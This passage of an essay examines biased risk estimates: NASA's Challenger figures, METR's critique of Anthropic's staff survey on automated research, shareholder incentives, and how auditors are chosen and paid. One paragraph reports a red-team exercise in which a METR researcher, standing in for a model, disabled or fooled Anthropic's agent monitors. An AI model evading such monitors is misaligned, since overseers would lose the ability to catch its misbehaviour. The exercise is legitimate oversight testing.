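Few companies would run five analyses from scratch. More often, a company would ask its assessors to recheck an assumption. The second estimate then shares most of its data with the first, so the chance of a lucky result rises more slowly than in the table. Each request may be reasonable, because a high estimate can contain a mistake, but nobody looks as hard for mistakes in a low one.

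A worried manager can create the opposite bias by running analyses until one puts the risk above the limit. If the true risk is half the limit, there is a 78% chance that at least one of five analyses will do so. The remedy in both cases is to fix the number of analyses in advance and report all of them.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

The best-known example of estimates that differed with people's jobs comes from the space shuttle. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the *Challenger* accident, Richard Feynman compared opinions about the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it near 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

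*Challenger* broke apart on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22% by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 by the managers'. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles, about one in every 68 missions.

Evidence for a better estimate was available. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought that careful work might bring the failure rate of a mature rocket slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials rejected the comparison because most of those rockets had carried no crew. They argued that the shuttle's chance of success was necessarily close to 1 because it carried people, so they based their estimate on the safety the programme required instead of the record of failures.

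They also treated warning signs as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals, called O-rings, in the joints of the booster rockets, in one case burning a third of the way through. NASA concluded that the seal had a safety factor of three, reasoning that the damage would have to be three times as deep to cause a failure. But the designers hadn't intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was happening that they didn't understand. In a passage that Motherboard quotes, Feynman wrote that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy".

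Feynman left open why the managers' figure was so low. They might have wanted to secure funding, or they might have believed the figure because they barely talked to their own engineers. The gap between the managers' and engineers' estimates therefore doesn't prove that money influenced anyone's estimate.

One mistake before the Challenger launch had little to do with interest. The night before, engineers and managers compared temperatures only for earlier flights that had damaged seals. Damage had occurred in both cold and warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. When the flights without damage are included, three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or above had damaged seals, compared with all four of the colder ones. Even the engineers who wanted to delay the launch didn't present the complete data, though it would have helped their case.

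### Sixteen members of staff

No AI developer has published an example as stark as NASA's, but METR's review of Anthropic's February report shows in detail how a reassuring conclusion can be based on weak evidence. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low", because Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of its researchers.

Most of Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one set of research problems. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The test's designer had chosen that threshold by judgement, and crossing it didn't show that the model could replace a researcher, only that this test couldn't rule it out.

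Anthropic therefore relied mainly on surveying 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Five did not at first choose the most reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

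METR (2026) found that this summary counted a missing answer as a "no". One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

The survey's 50% cutoff matters more than the missing answer. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a thousand. Sixteen people who all put the chance at 40% would have produced the most reassuring result possible. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting staff write in any percentage.

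METR also objected to the survey's framing. The title referred to the safety level that a "yes" might trigger, and the opening line described staff's answers as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it plausible that these words nudged people towards lower answers.

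Following up only with the people who gave alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees think a model could replace a junior colleague, and that one in five of all employees misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey produces 32 alarming answers, 16 of them from misreadings. If managers talk honestly with those 32 people, the misreadings are corrected and 16 alarming answers remain. The true number is 20, but nobody follows up with the four worried employees whose misreading made their answers reassuring. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

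One weakness in the survey could have made the model look more dangerous rather than safer. METR distrusts such surveys partly because of its own 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had worked 19% slower. Staff who overrate AI's help in this way would exaggerate how close a model is to replacing them.

Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate research. METR's most important objection was that progress could speed up dangerously without full automation. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose the direction. A survey about whether the model could replace a whole employee could miss this kind of speedup.

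METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low, but it probably would have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. Those months of public use are good evidence, but they came after Anthropic chose its rating in February. The rating was probably correct, but Anthropic hadn't provided enough evidence to show that.

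Anthropic responded to part of this. METR expected it to correct the sentence about the missing answer and to add that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements in tools. The objections about the 50% option, the framing and partial automation remained in METR's updated review. By August, Anthropic had added a test with a stated pass mark for replacing its research staff. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged being less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. By then, according to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of engineers thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months.

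### What the assessors own

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so an assessor who recommends a delay may lower her own wealth. Say she holds $3 million in shares and expects a month's delay to cut their price by 4%. The delay would cost her $120,000. If the company releases the model without the extra filter, there is a 1 in 19,000 chance a year of a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless, which is an expected loss of about $158. Her shares therefore give her roughly 760 times as much reason to avoid the delay as to avoid the catastrophe. She presumably also cares about the people who would die, and about her reputation. But those motives have to outweigh her financial interest. (The numbers are invented.)

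Anthropic sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. Its staff could then sell their holdings more easily and check the share price every day. The listing also put some pressure on the company to be candid, because listed companies must disclose material risks and investors can sue if they hide them.

There is no public evidence that these incentives changed any of Anthropic's estimates, and several of its decisions went against them. The company raised three of its four main risk ratings shortly before the offering and paused general releases of new advanced models shortly after it. Perhaps the incentives had no effect, or other motives outweighed them. But a reputation for caution may also attract customers and investors, so these decisions may have served the company's financial interest too.

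A company could test whether its risk assessors' equity affects their estimates. Assessors already make forecasts about matters that resolve within months, such as whether outside testers will defeat a filter. An independent researcher could check whether assessors with larger holdings are more optimistic than their colleagues, and whether they become more optimistic before a sale. A company could also pay its risk assessors in cash instead of equity.

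### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside review, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, can reproduce the conflict if the company hires the reviewer. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting factories had to commission a yearly environmental audit and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors reported only 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particulate pollution, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

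The researchers ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly assigned auditors to about half of the plants and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Another team repeated some of the measurements as a check, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so hiring more honest people can't fully explain the difference. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected regulators to see the real figures.

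The trial changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The auditors in Gujarat were also falsifying measurements, which is much cruder than choosing a convenient scenario. Still, there is a good case for copying the system, because a reviewer who wants to be hired again has the same reason to please an AI company as an auditor has to please a factory.

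The checks on the auditors would be the hardest part to copy, because nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe the way an inspector can remeasure the dust in a chimney. A second reviewer could still repeat the parts that have a right answer, by rerunning a sample of tests or asking the 16 members of staff the same question in neutral words.

### Getting better estimates from inside

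Employees see a company's work every day, unlike outside reviewers, who see it for a few weeks. In a prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets were more accurate than the companies' own expert forecasts, with an average squared error up to 25% lower.

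Traders in Google's market overestimated the chance of outcomes that would be good for the company. In an earlier study with Justin Wolfers, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that new employees were more optimistic than others, and that the optimistic bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. Good news could raise both the price and everyone's mood, so this doesn't prove that owning shares causes optimism, but a newly listed AI company has reason to watch for the same pattern. The bias at Google shrank over time, as experienced traders bet against it and less skilled ones left.

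An AI company could run a prediction market on whether its next model will cross a capability threshold, or whether it will find another gap in its safeguards before the next Risk Report. It couldn't usefully run one on a catastrophe, because traders who bet on it correctly might not survive to be paid. The main benefit might be showing executives when staff disagree with an official estimate. If the assessors estimate a 5% chance that a filter will fail within a month and the market price implies 30%, someone should find out why before the release.

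A cheaper method is to have people write down their estimates before they discuss them. *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 144 students answered factual questions, and some saw other people's answers before answering again. Those students' answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. A meeting can have the same effect on a panel of assessors, and the chief executive will then mistake their agreement for evidence that the estimate is right. Murray and colleagues' cybersecurity experts avoided part of this problem by giving their first estimates before their workshop.

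Having employees write their estimates separately doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose each of 16 employees errs by a typical factor of three, and all of them work from an assumption that halves the risk. Averaging their estimates on the logarithmic scale reduces the random error to a factor of about 1.3, but the average is still centred on half the true risk. The panel has to include people with different employers and different assumptions.

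Published records of past estimates can reveal a shared bias. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with what happened. The analysts were well calibrated but somewhat underconfident, and the researchers could use this record to improve the forecasts by moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. A similar record might show that a company's assessors keep expecting its models to pass a test later than they do, and by how much.

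The company would have to publish the questions before it knew the answers. Otherwise, it could show only its successes. Anthropic's correction of its February rating for known biological weapons is a start, because readers can compare the old assessment with the new one. But they can't work out how large the error was, because the ratings are in words.

### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

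Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets stricter rules for outside reviewers than for the staff who write its Risk Reports. A reviewing organization must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who conduct the review, and anyone above them in their organization, must not have a financial interest either, or be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic staff. Anthropic's internal experts draft the reports, and the chief executive, a founder with a large shareholding, approves them together with the Responsible Scaling Officer.

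These rules deal well with personal conflicts but less well with the problem in Gujarat. Anthropic still selects the reviewers, although it must consult its board and get the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The rules on selection don't cover who pays. They discourage using teams whose income and reputation depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a team that got 80% of its income from them might still qualify. A smaller difficulty is that index funds may hold Anthropic's stock after the share offering, so the company will need to say whether a reviewer's pension counts as a financial interest.

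The larger weakness is that Anthropic often doesn't need to commission an outside review. It must do so only if a report both omits information an outside researcher would need and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed its threshold for automated research. In February, METR found that assessment poorly supported. If Anthropic underestimates how much research its models can do, it also avoids having to let an outsider check the estimate.

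The Trust can ask for a review at any time, but The Next Web reports that it hadn't done so for the August report. Mowshowitz thinks it should at least ask for one next time. A better rule would require a review of every Risk Report, with the Trust choosing the reviewer at random from a list of qualified organizations.

METR's work for Anthropic is the best evidence of how such reviews go in practice. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) then reviewed the company's sabotage assessment of Opus 4.6, with access to five passages that the public couldn't read, and after that the section on automated research. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it is planning to work with METR again, on an independent review of its recent incidents. Repeated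 work for the same company could make a reviewer reluctant to offend it. METR nevertheless published its view that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which suggests that repeated work doesn't always have this effect.

METR disclosed that, because the process was a pilot, Anthropic could veto the whole review as well as redact sensitive details. Anthropic did neither. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. In future, METR wants the company to be able to redact details but not veto a review. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish their concerns.

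METR also handled corrections well. If a company fixes its report before the review comes out, readers never learn how serious the original problems were. METR published one review of the report it first received and another that took the expected changes into account.

Slow reviews are harder to fix. METR began its official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had assessed the stronger Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. The policy sets a 30-day target for comments, which would help, but a review that arrives after a decision can only improve later decisions.

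### Evaluators with desks inside the company

An embedded evaluator can see an estimate while staff are still working on it. She might learn that the assessors ran four earlier analyses, or that a manager removed a dissenter's estimate from the final draft, neither of which a finished report would show.

METR has tried a small version of this. According to its June progress report, one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour (METR, 2026). Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote that none of the new weaknesses was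 as severe as those it already knew about, which is limited comfort because it means the company already knew of worse ones.

The companies that have agreed to admit evaluators also choose which organizations to admit, and can limit what those organizations see. An evaluator who works beside a team for a year may also come to share its assumptions. The American nuclear industry has partly addressed both problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at every operating plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Plant owners pay most of the NRC's costs through fees, but an owner can't choose its inspector or withhold payment after a critical report.

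### Auditors under the White House accord and in Illinois

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can leave. If each company also picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. The board committee would help most if it hired the auditor and received the findings before the chief executive did.

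Illinois has gone further than the accord and Anthropic's policy by legally requiring audits of AI developers, so a company there can't skip an audit when it expects a bad result. But the audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, and they were still badly wrong. The Illinois law will do much more to correct a company's estimates if the state assigns the auditors and pays them from a fund that every developer pays into.

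What the auditors examine also matters. Auditors who check only whether a company followed its own procedures could approve the February survey, because Anthropic did ask 16 people and did report a result. To find the survey's faults, an auditor would have to read the questions, ask what happened to the five alarming answers, and notice that nobody could have answered "1%".
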